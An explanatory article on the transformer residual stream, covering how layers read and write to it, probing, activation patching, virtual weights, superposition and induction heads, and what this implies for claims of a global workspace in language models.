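# Evidence that the transformer residual stream works as a communication channel, and what it shows about a global workspace

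## The residual stream and the claim that it is a shared channel

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, including those that power ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Inside the network, each piece of the text has a long list of numbers attached to it, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call this list the residual stream.

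Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use this description in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field. The description assumes that layers near the end of the network use content that layers near the beginning put there. The architecture allows this, but how far trained models do it is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle because "use" can mean several things.

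### From text to prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones. At this point a vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to.

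The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a head copies information from earlier token positions to the present one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what a head adds at position i as a weighted sum over all positions j up to and including i:

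head output at i = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV

Here x(j) is the vector at position j as it enters the layer. The weights a(i,j) are positive and sum to one. They come from the QK matrix, which scores how well the vector at i matches the vector at j and so determines where the head attends. The OV matrix (W_OV in the formula) determines what the head moves and in which direction it is added to the receiving vector.

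The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works at one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number through a nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector it adds back to the original. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

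This literature uses "read" and "write" in a narrow sense. A component reads from the stream when its input is a linear projection of the stream's vector, meaning the vector multiplied by a matrix. It writes when it adds a vector back to the stream.

### The update rule

If h(l) stands for the state of the stream after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F is everything the next layer computes: the output of its attention heads, plus the output of its MLP layer, which works on the vector after the heads have added to it. Every layer has its own F, with its own weights. Applying the rule over and over, from the embedding h(0) up to layer L, gives

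h(L) = h(0) + F(h(0)) + F(h(1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

Because of the plus sign, a layer's output stays in the total unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. In a plain network, where h(l+1) = F(h(l)), layer 40 would receive what layer 3 computed only if each of the 36 layers in between passed it on.

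The model's output has the same additive structure. Because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the score of each vocabulary token is the sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP layer. The embedding's contribution is the simplest case of a signal from the bottom of the network directly affecting the output. Elhage and colleagues observe that it often seems to capture word pairs that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

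One complication the equations leave out is normalisation. Each attention or MLP component rescales the vector to a standard size before reading it. Barez and colleagues omit this step from their notation because, for a given input, it mostly amounts to multiplying by a single number. That is fair, but if the stream has grown by the time it reaches a late layer, a fixed early contribution makes up a smaller share of what that layer receives.

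The other complication is that terms in the sum can cancel. Suppose the stream has only two entries, the embedding is (2, 0), layer 1 adds (0, 3) and layer 5 adds (0, −3). After layer 5 the stream is back at (2, 0). Layer 1's contribution is still in the unrolled equation, but nothing in layer 6 can read it.

### One stream for each token

Each token position has its own residual stream, so a text of 500 tokens has 500 streams, not one shared pool. They can be pictured as a grid in which each column is a token position and each row is a layer. Going up a column, each layer adds to the same vector. Only attention carries content from one column to another, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

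An attention head in layer 20 reads the residual streams at other tokens as they are after layer 19, and has no access to their state after layer 3. Suppose layer 3 writes something at the first token of a sentence, and a layer 20 head at the last token needs to read it. Either the content stays in the first token's stream through the 16 layers in between, or an earlier head copies it into another token's stream, where it then has to stay. In both cases, the later head can read the content only because it persists in a stream across layers.

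Information also cannot pass from late layers back to early ones, except through the token the model produces, which the early layers process at the next position. "Early" could mean early in the text or early in the stack of layers, but in the premise here it means early in the stack.

### Four versions of the premise

Suppose a model with 24 layers reads the unfinished sentence "Alice met Tom at the station, and Tom handed the letter to" and gives "Alice" a high probability as the next word. The embedding adds the name to the residual stream at the first position, and the first few layers may add that this is a person and probably a woman. One could make four claims about what happens to this content later, each stronger than the one before.

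The weakest claim is that the content is still present, so that someone with all the late-layer vectors could in principle work out that the first word was "Alice" and not "Clara". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, quite generally, different input texts produce different sets of internal vectors, so the vectors determine the text exactly. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, none of which found two texts with the same vectors, and presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the exact input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the hard part is finding the text efficiently.

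Everything an early layer computes is a function of the input text, so anyone who can recover the text can recompute all of it, including contributions that a later layer has since cancelled. (In the two-number example above, the surviving embedding (2, 0) may still identify the token.) Presence in this sense is almost automatic, and it holds for the comma as much as for the name. The trace that distinguishes one text from another may still be far too faint for any later layer to respond to.

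A stronger claim is that the content is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the stream. A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the text. In the example, a probe on the vector at "to", after layer 18, might pick "Alice" out of a list of fifty names. That would show that something about the name has travelled from the first column to the last, in a form simple enough for a small classifier to use. Barez and colleagues recount how studies of this kind, mostly between 2016 and 2019, found many such properties inside language models, from syntactic categories to sentence length. But the probe is not part of the model. It might recover the number of letters in "Alice" from the same vector just as well, even if nothing in the model ever responds to that number.

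The next claim is that a later component reads the content. For example, a head or neuron in layer 20 has input weights that pick up the direction representing the name, so a different name would have changed its output. The product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, which researchers call virtual weights, gives a first indication of whether the later layer can read what the earlier one wrote.

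The strongest claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the content, so that if the name in the stream is changed, "Alice" is no longer highly probable. A component can read content that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. For example, the head in layer 20 may write a result that a head in layer 22 cancels, or one that doesn't affect the next word.

### Why the premise matters for global workspace theory

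The difference between these claims also matters in a debate about consciousness. Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars and developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that the mind has many specialised processes that mostly run unconsciously and in parallel. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) describes the workspace as a central clearing-house with limited capacity that gathers information from these processes and makes it available to them all. On this theory, whatever enters the workspace is conscious. The paper reports that a number of people thought standard language models had no such workspace. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of what the residual stream holds does function as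 one. They reason that a common format would be useful because a model could write an intermediate result once and many processes could then read it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, similarly describes conscious processing as the temporary selection of one piece of information and its broadcast to all receiving processors. A workspace in the stream therefore requires one of the stronger versions of the claim that the stream is a shared channel, since content that only an outside probe reads has not reached any receiver. Even a stronger version would not establish a workspace, because the theory also requires limited capacity and selection, and a channel can lack both.

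### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can decode, researchers have to change something inside the model. The standard method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting some of a model's internal values during a run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. This technique and its slight variants are also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

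*PatchLens* (2026) gives a small example. The model completes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the internal vectors from the source run. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the vector at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was sufficient in that context to bring about the Eiffel Tower answer. The shift shows that the rest of the model uses the vector, whereas a probe could have shown only that the vector contained information about the landmark.

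If patching a position does not shift the answer, that position may still carry the relevant information. Two positions may both carry the landmark, in which case the model can work from the copy the researcher left alone, even though it would have used the other one too. The inference in *PatchLens* that the information was somewhere else therefore does not quite follow. Barez and colleagues make a related point, that causal analyses can identify one genuine pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

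Some experiments insert zeros instead of values from another run. This removes the content without needing a second prompt, but it may also give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. A drop in performance could then be due to the unusual vector as much as to the missing content.

Positive results also need care. Suppose the source prompt is the sentence about Alice, the target prompt has "Clara" instead, and each name is a single token. Patching the first position before layer 1 turns the target prompt into the source prompt, so the output must match the source run. Patching the last position after layer 24 must have the same effect, since the prediction comes from that vector alone. Patching the first position after layer 24 cannot affect the prediction. All three results would also hold for a model with random weights. Researchers learn about the trained model from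 how the effect changes between these cases, which is one reason they repeat the patch across many layers and positions. If patching the first position after layer 15 still changes the answer, at least one of the last nine layers uses information about the name from that position.

Patching the whole vector at the first position after layer 15 still does not show whether late layers directly read what early layers wrote. That vector contains the original embedding and the output of layer 3, but also whatever layer 14 added. Layer 3's contribution may have stayed in the stream unchanged for twelve layers, or a series of layers may each have read the name and written it again, in which case the late layers depend on the early ones only through those intermediate layers. The patch gives the same result in both cases. Distinguishing them requires replacing only what a single early component wrote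 and measuring the effect on a particular later component while holding the layers in between fixed.

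## How a later layer can read an earlier layer's output

Researchers can partly determine from a model's weights alone whether a later layer reads an earlier layer's output directly or through the layers between them. Patching a whole vector cannot distinguish these cases. Components only add vectors to the residual stream and take linear projections of it. From this, Elhage and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly any component connects to any later one, however many layers separate them.

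### Virtual weights

Take the MLP layers in layer 3 and layer 20 of some model, at the same token position. Let a be the list of neuron values in layer 3. That layer writes W_out · a to the stream, where W_out is its output matrix. Layer 20 reads the stream's vector x by multiplying it by an input matrix W_in. With vectors as columns, so that matrices multiply from the left, layer 20 receives

W_in · x = W_in · (W_out · a + everything else) = (W_in · W_out) · a + W_in · (everything else)

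The product W_in · W_out holds the virtual weights between the two layers. They act like the weights between neighbouring layers in a plain network, although the model doesn't store them and 16 layers lie in between. Each entry is the dot product of the direction one early neuron writes to and the direction one late neuron reads from. If the entry is 0.5, raising the early neuron's value by 1 raises the late neuron's input by 0.5. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Any two of its MLP layers therefore have 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, virtual weights between them.

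The derivation is the same for layers 3 and 20 as for layers 3 and 4, however many layers lie between them. This depends on the residual stream being linear throughout, which Elhage and colleagues note is unusual. Even ResNets, the image-recognition networks with the most similar design, apply a nonlinear function to their residual stream.

An attention head has three input matrices, one each for its queries, keys and values. Every earlier component therefore has three sets of virtual weights connecting it to the head, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains. The head computes its query from the stream at the current token, and its keys and values from the streams at the tokens it can attend to.

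### Four numbers, several messages

Four dimensions are enough to show how messages share a stream. Suppose the embedding is (0, 0, 0, 7). Component A, in an early layer, writes the number 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which means that it adds (3, 4, 0, 0). Component B then writes 10 along (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), and component C writes 2 along (0, 0, 1, 0). The stream is now

(0, 0, 0, 7) + (3, 4, 0, 0) + (8, −6, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 0) = (11, −2, 2, 7)

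None of the four entries is 5. But a later component with the read direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) takes the dot product

0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 6.6 − 1.6 = 5

and gets A's number back exactly. It does so because the embedding and the directions of B and C are all perpendicular to A's direction, meaning that their dot products with it are zero. The virtual weight from A to this reader is 1, and those from B and C are 0. Another component with the read direction (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) would get B's 10 from the same vector.

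A message of one number needs one direction. An attention head typically writes 64 or 128 numbers at once and needs that many directions, which together make up a subspace. If two components write to perpendicular subspaces, a later component can read either one without picking up the other. A layer can therefore send different information to different later layers.

Later writes leave A's message intact as long as they are perpendicular to A's direction. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads clear earlier messages by writing their negatives. A message can also become unreadable by accident. If a later component writes 4 along A's direction, the reader gets 9 and cannot separate A's 5 from the added 4.

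Now suppose B writes along (0.8, −0.35, 0, 0) instead. The dot product of this direction with A's is 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.2, so the two overlap slightly. B's 10 adds (8, −3.5, 0, 0), the stream becomes (11, 0.5, 2, 7), and the reader gets 6.6 + 0.4 = 7. The extra 2 is interference, equal to B's 10 multiplied by the overlap of 0.2. On a token where B writes nothing, the reader still gets 5.

With four messages in four dimensions, a reader that uses a different direction could avoid the problem. The read direction (0.41, 0.94, 0, 0), rounded to two decimals, is perpendicular to B's new direction and gives 5 again. With a fifth message, at least some readers could no longer avoid the problem, because five directions in a four-dimensional space cannot all be independent. No set of linear reads then recovers all five numbers in every case.

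### Why single entries of the stream need not mean anything

A's number was spread over two entries of the stream, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer messages that occupy only one. Take any rotation R of the space and let Rᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Replace every output matrix W_out with R · W_out and every input matrix W_in with W_in · Rᵀ. Every vector in the stream changes, but

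(W_in · Rᵀ) · (R · W_out) = W_in · W_out

so the virtual weights stay the same, and so does the model's behaviour. Researchers call this having no privileged basis. One consequence is that it makes little sense to ask what entry 417 of the stream represents. The same question about a neuron is more reasonable, because each neuron's value passes through a nonlinear function by itself.

Trained models do not quite fit this picture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream, 20 to 60 of the entries took extreme values in a typical layer. If the model's directions were arbitrary, large features should be spread thinly over all the entries. The researchers then trained a version whose normalisation treats all directions alike, and rotated its weights in the way just described.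 Its loss, the prediction error that training minimises, barely changed. The rotation argument therefore holds for what the model computes, but something in training still favours particular entries.

The suspected cause of the privileged basis is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a thought experiment in which you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate them back. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. The privileged basis matters to anyone who inspects single entries of the residual stream, but it doesn't affect virtual weights, which are the same under any rotation.

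### More writers than dimensions

Far more components write to the stream than it has dimensions, so they can't all write in mutually perpendicular directions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with 50 layers. By layer 25, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is 25 × 4 = 100 times its number of dimensions, and about as many neurons in the layers above will read from it. Attention heads write to the stream too. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads in one layer write 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, as many as the stream has dimensions, and the model has 12 such layers.

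Token embeddings occupy part of the space from the start, but apparently not much of it. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to their models' embedding and unembedding matrices. In models with wide streams, both matrices mostly used a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, sharing some directions but not others. This leaves most dimensions free for the layers in between. The paper doesn't report the exact fraction, but even if the two matrices used no dimensions, the ratio in the 50-layer model would still be about 100.

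That ratio counts neurons, so it shows that they can't each have a separate dimension, but not how many distinct messages are in the stream at any one moment. Many neurons may be close to zero on a given token, and several may write much the same thing.

If there are more messages than dimensions, the model has to store them in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. (A feature is a property that the model represents, such as that the text is in French.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this when trained to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, a network kept the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped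 the other three. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network stored additional features in overlapping directions.

This happened only when the output passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU can filter out weak interference. If the network first subtracts 0.3, an interference of 0.2 becomes zero, while a real signal of 1 becomes 0.7. MLP neurons in a transformer also apply a nonlinear function to their input, so they could filter in a similar way.

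Interference shrinks as the stream gets wider. For two random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 1/√m. That is 0.5 in the four-dimensional example, 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in a stream with 10,000 dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that the most even arrangements can keep overlaps this small for up to about m²/2 directions, or roughly 295,000 for GPT-2 small.

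Interference from several features adds up. If k other features are active, each with strength 1 and a random sign, the total interference is typically about √(k/m), where m is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, the interference is about 0.1 against a signal of 1, and a neuron could filter it out. With 10,000 active features, it would be as large as the signal. A stream can therefore hold a very large number of features as long as few of them are active on the same token.

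Showing that large language models pack their streams in this way is harder. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* predicts that loss due to overlapping features should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for openly available language models, close to the predicted 1. It also cautions that the supporting measurements concern the unembedding and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

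### Large virtual weights that do nothing useful

Superposition makes virtual weights harder to interpret. Training cannot set the 9.4 million virtual weights between two MLP layers independently, because changing the direction one neuron writes in changes its connection to every later neuron. Some connections will therefore be by-products of others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such by-products in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

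In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters. Written out in full, it has about 331 million virtual weights connecting its tokens, positions, learned features and output scores. The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect.

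The three researchers ranked the virtual weights by their effect on the model's output and removed the 70% with the least effect. The loss rose by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), in a model whose final training loss was about 3.3. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more, so size was a poor measure of importance. Some large virtual weights in this model did matter. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, and those connections improved the predictions. But a large virtual weight between layer 3 and layer 20 would not by itself show that the connection helps the model, or even that it affects the output much.

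### What the formula leaves out

Turner and colleagues' model doesn't use normalisation, but almost all transformers do. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another learned number. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the merger is exact only if one treats the divisor as a constant, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. Some newer models, including Llama 2, use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

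In the four-dimensional example, the root mean square of (11, −2, 2, 7) is 6.67, so with RMSNorm the reader gets 5 / 6.67 = 0.75 instead of 5. If C writes 20 instead of 2, the root mean square rises to 11.98 and the reader gets 0.42. C has nearly halved the reading of A's message, even though its direction is perpendicular to A's. Perpendicular subspaces keep messages from mixing, but a large write to one subspace weakens the readings of the others.

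The nonlinear functions inside components are a more serious limit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that a virtual weight covers only the stretch of stream between one write and one read. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 reads along A's direction and outputs only the part of its input above 6. Leaving normalisation aside, A's message of 5 produces no output on its own, but B's interference of 2 raises the input to 7, so the neuron outputs 1. A's effect on later layers through this neuron therefore depends on what else is in the stream, and no fixed matrix describes the route from A through layer 10 to layer 20. The virtual weights from A to layer 20 are still correct, but they cover only the direct route.

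Attention is nonlinear too, because the weights that determine where a head attends depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues recorded these weights in one run and held them fixed in the next, which makes a model without MLP layers a linear function of its input tokens. They could not linearise MLP layers in the same way. The models they analysed in detail had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

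### Trained and untrained models

The algebra also holds for a transformer with random weights, which has the same additive stream as a trained one and a full set of virtual weights. In an untrained GPT-2 small, the write direction of a neuron in the lowest layer and the read direction of one in the highest would typically overlap by about 0.036 and almost never by exactly zero. The derivation therefore proves that late layers can read early ones in every network of this kind, trained or not, but it gives no evidence that trained models make use of this.

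Comparing trained weights with random ones gives some evidence. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For a component with output matrix W and a later one with input matrix R, Wang calculates

C = ‖R · W‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This extends a score that Elhage and colleagues used for pairs of attention heads. If the two components have random orientations in a stream of d dimensions, C² averages exactly 1/d.

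In the untrained versions of these models, only 2–3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations above this chance level, and a similar share were as far below it. In the trained models, 70–89% of pairs were at least that far above or below chance. Some heads had become unusually well placed to read each other, while others had moved closer to perpendicular than chance would produce. If the neurons of GPT-2 small had random directions, about 14 of their roughly 620 million pairs would have an overlap of 0.2 or more. In the trained model, 140,927 pairs do.

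In GPT-2 small, the attention heads in the first layer (layer 0 in Wang's numbering) connect strongly to the heads in the last two layers, 10 and 11, but less than chance to those in layers 1 to 7. The MLP neurons in every layer also tend to read the token embedding more than chance would predict. The share of neurons above chance minus the share below it rises from 8 percentage points in layer 0 to 88 in layer 11.

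Random weights do not produce this pattern, so training must have shaped the connections between distant layers. But Wang calculated all of this from the weights alone, and describes the result as a map of potential connectivity, not of the information that actually passes between layers. A head in layer 0 may have a strong connection to layer 11 and still send almost nothing through it on ordinary text.

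## Attention heads that build on earlier heads

Weights show which heads could read the output of earlier heads. To find heads that actually do, Elhage and colleagues analyzed a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. No other layer lies between the two, so any effect of a first-layer head on a second-layer head passes directly through the residual stream. They found pairs of heads that together continue repeated phrases. The later head in each pair, which they named an induction head, depends on what the earlier one writes.

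### Queries, keys and values

For a head at the current token i, the attention score of an earlier token j is, up to a constant,

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j)

where x(i) and x(j) are the stream's vectors at the two tokens, which supply the query and the key. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights.

Suppose a head in an earlier layer has written to both streams. Then x(i) = r(i) + e(i) and x(j) = r(j) + e(j), where e is the earlier head's output and r is everything else. As Wang shows, the score splits exactly into four terms:

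r(i)ᵀ · W_QK · r(j) + r(i)ᵀ · W_QK · e(j) + e(i)ᵀ · W_QK · r(j) + e(i)ᵀ · W_QK · e(j)

In r(i)ᵀ · W_QK · e(j), the earlier head's output enters through the key, which is called key composition, or K-composition. In e(i)ᵀ · W_QK · r(j), it enters through the query, which is called query composition, or Q-composition. The last term combines the two.

In value composition, or V-composition, the later head copies content that the earlier head had already brought from another token. This changes what the later head moves but not its attention weights. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair moves information forward by two tokens. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the two heads' corresponding matrices. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs across different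 layers that could combine this way.

### The composition score

The composition score measures how well a later head is placed to read an earlier one. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is the same matrix norm as in Wang's score, called the Frobenius norm. For Q-composition, the transpose of W_QK takes its place, and for V-composition, the later head's own OV matrix does. Random matrices overlap a little too, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes.

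The score reaches 1 only if the earlier head writes in a single direction and the later head reads in that same direction. Most heads use many directions, so even a good match scores far lower. Suppose the earlier head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and the later head reads equally strongly in the same 64. The score is then 1/8, or 0.125, compared with about 0.036 for a random pair in a 768-dimensional stream. If the two heads share only one of those directions and the rest are perpendicular, the score is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is below chance even though the earlier head can still send a number along the shared direction. This weakness makes the raw score unreliable in GPT-2.

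### An induction head, step by step

If each word in the text "the copper kettle and the copper" is one token, a good guess for the next token is "kettle", because "kettle" followed "copper" earlier in the text.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current stream. It writes this to a different subspace from the one that holds the current token's own identity, so each stream now contains both:

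| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none |
| 2 | copper | the |
| 3 | kettle | copper |
| 4 | and | kettle |
| 5 | the | and |
| 6 | copper | the |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 6 forms its query from the current token, "copper", and its keys from the records in the right-hand column. The record at position 3 is "copper", so that position scores high and the head attends there. This is K-composition, because the earlier head's output determines the key.

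The induction head's OV matrix then copies the identity of the token at position 3, "kettle", into the stream at position 6. The unembedding turns this into a higher score for "kettle" as the next word. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the stream.

The word "kettle" determines what the head copies but plays no part in the match. Anyone who looked only at the induction head's attention pattern would see attention from "copper" to "kettle" and could easily miss the previous-token head that makes this possible.

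A model with one attention layer cannot form an induction head. A head computes each attention score from just two vectors, and without an earlier layer the vector at position 3 contains nothing about the word at position 2. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models can instead learn a large table of three-token patterns, such as a higher score for "mind" after "in" if "keep" came earlier. These patterns interfere with each other. A single head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". An induction head needs no such table because the same rule works for any pair of tokens.

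### Testing the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of which words follow which is no help here. In the repeats, the induction heads still attended to the token that had come next the time before. Researchers now use this test as a standard measure. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, for instance, a 2026 paper on induction heads, repeats a sequence of N = 1,000 tokens once and calculates

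I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1)

where the sum runs over the tokens i of the second copy, except the last. A head scores 1 if every token in the second copy gives all its attention to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

Random tokens show what a head does but not how it does it. To check the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights along each step. The proposed matching step corresponds to the matrix

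W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_OV · W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix, W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. Each entry gives the effect on the attention score when one token is the current token and another is in the record. For the head to match identical tokens, the entries that pair a token with itself should be large. The copying step has a similar matrix, made from the embedding, the induction head's OV matrix and the unembedding, in which attending to a token should raise that same token's score.

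With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarised each one by its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. In a vocabulary of two tokens, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) makes each token support itself and has eigenvalues 2 and 2. If the rows are (0, 2) and (2, 0), each token supports the other and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Matching and copying should therefore produce mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive.

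All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both the matching matrix and the copying matrix. The researchers had picked these heads for their high K-composition, but that doesn't explain the result. A high composition score only means that the product of the matrices being composed is large. It gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in the matching matrix, and it doesn't involve the copying matrix at all. The check is strong evidence but not a proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own scores.

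Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the same explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a token with the key at the token before it, in a learned proportion. This gives a one-layer model the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. Ordinary one-layer models show little in-context learning, which here means getting better at predicting a text as more of it becomes available, but the modified one-layer models developed it. The first layer of an ordinary two-layer model therefore seems to contribute mainly this record of the previous token.

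### Chains of value composition

In the two-layer model, the original composition scores showed strong K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two back. Those second-layer heads all used its output for the same purpose.

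Many individually weak cases of V-composition could still matter when added together. Elhage and colleagues checked this with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a computation and measures the effect. It takes four runs of the model on the same text:

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every head's attention weights. All later runs use these saved weights.
2. In the second run, the heads compute their outputs, but the researchers save these outputs and add zeros to the stream instead. The prediction then depends only on the embedding.
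3. In the third run, they add the outputs saved in the second run. These include what each head does with the embedding, but not what it does with another head's output. The researchers again save the new outputs that the heads compute.
4. In the fourth run, they add the outputs saved in the third run, which do include the effect of one head moving what another had written.

The contribution of V-composition, measured as the difference in loss between the third and fourth runs, was small. Most of the benefit from attention came from individual heads in the second layer. The experiment cannot measure Q- or K-composition because it keeps the attention weights fixed in every run. The second-layer heads therefore attend to the right places even when the previous-token head adds nothing to the stream.

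### The correction

The composition scores in the original paper came from faulty code. Elhage and colleagues later published a correction, in which they traced the error to a library they had written to speed up calculations with large matrices that are products of much smaller ones. Swapping the factors of a product preserves some properties, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the non-zero eigenvalues. The library used this shortcut for the Frobenius norm too, but swapping the factors can change that norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB contains only zeros and has norm 0, but BA has norm 1.

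For K-composition, the researchers meant to calculate ‖W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_O · W_V‖, where W_Q and W_K are the later head's query and key matrices, and W_O and W_V are the earlier head's output and value matrices. The code instead calculated either ‖W_K · W_O · W_V · W_Qᵀ‖ or ‖W_V · W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_O‖. The Q- and V-composition scores had the same error.

The faulty formula happened to detect induction heads well. It measured how much the later head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head moved data into. Induction heads should do this, so the diagram highlighted them and filtered out other kinds of composition.

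The bug affected only one diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall than first reported. Mainly, two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the paper's observation that induction heads in other models often match on more than one preceding token.

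The correction does not undermine the mechanism, because the random-token test and the eigenvalue check did not use the faulty scores. The ablation of V-composition, which measured loss directly, did not use them either. But the original claim that only one first-layer head took part in significant composition no longer holds, and the model was less simple than it had seemed.

### Induction heads in larger models

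Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer, usually in a short period early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, rose sharply from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

Some of these heads do more than copy exact tokens. One head in layer 7 of the 40-layer model continues repeated random sequences. When given the same passage in English, French and German, it also attends to the word in the earlier language that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Its output does not always directly raise the score of the correct word, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process it further.

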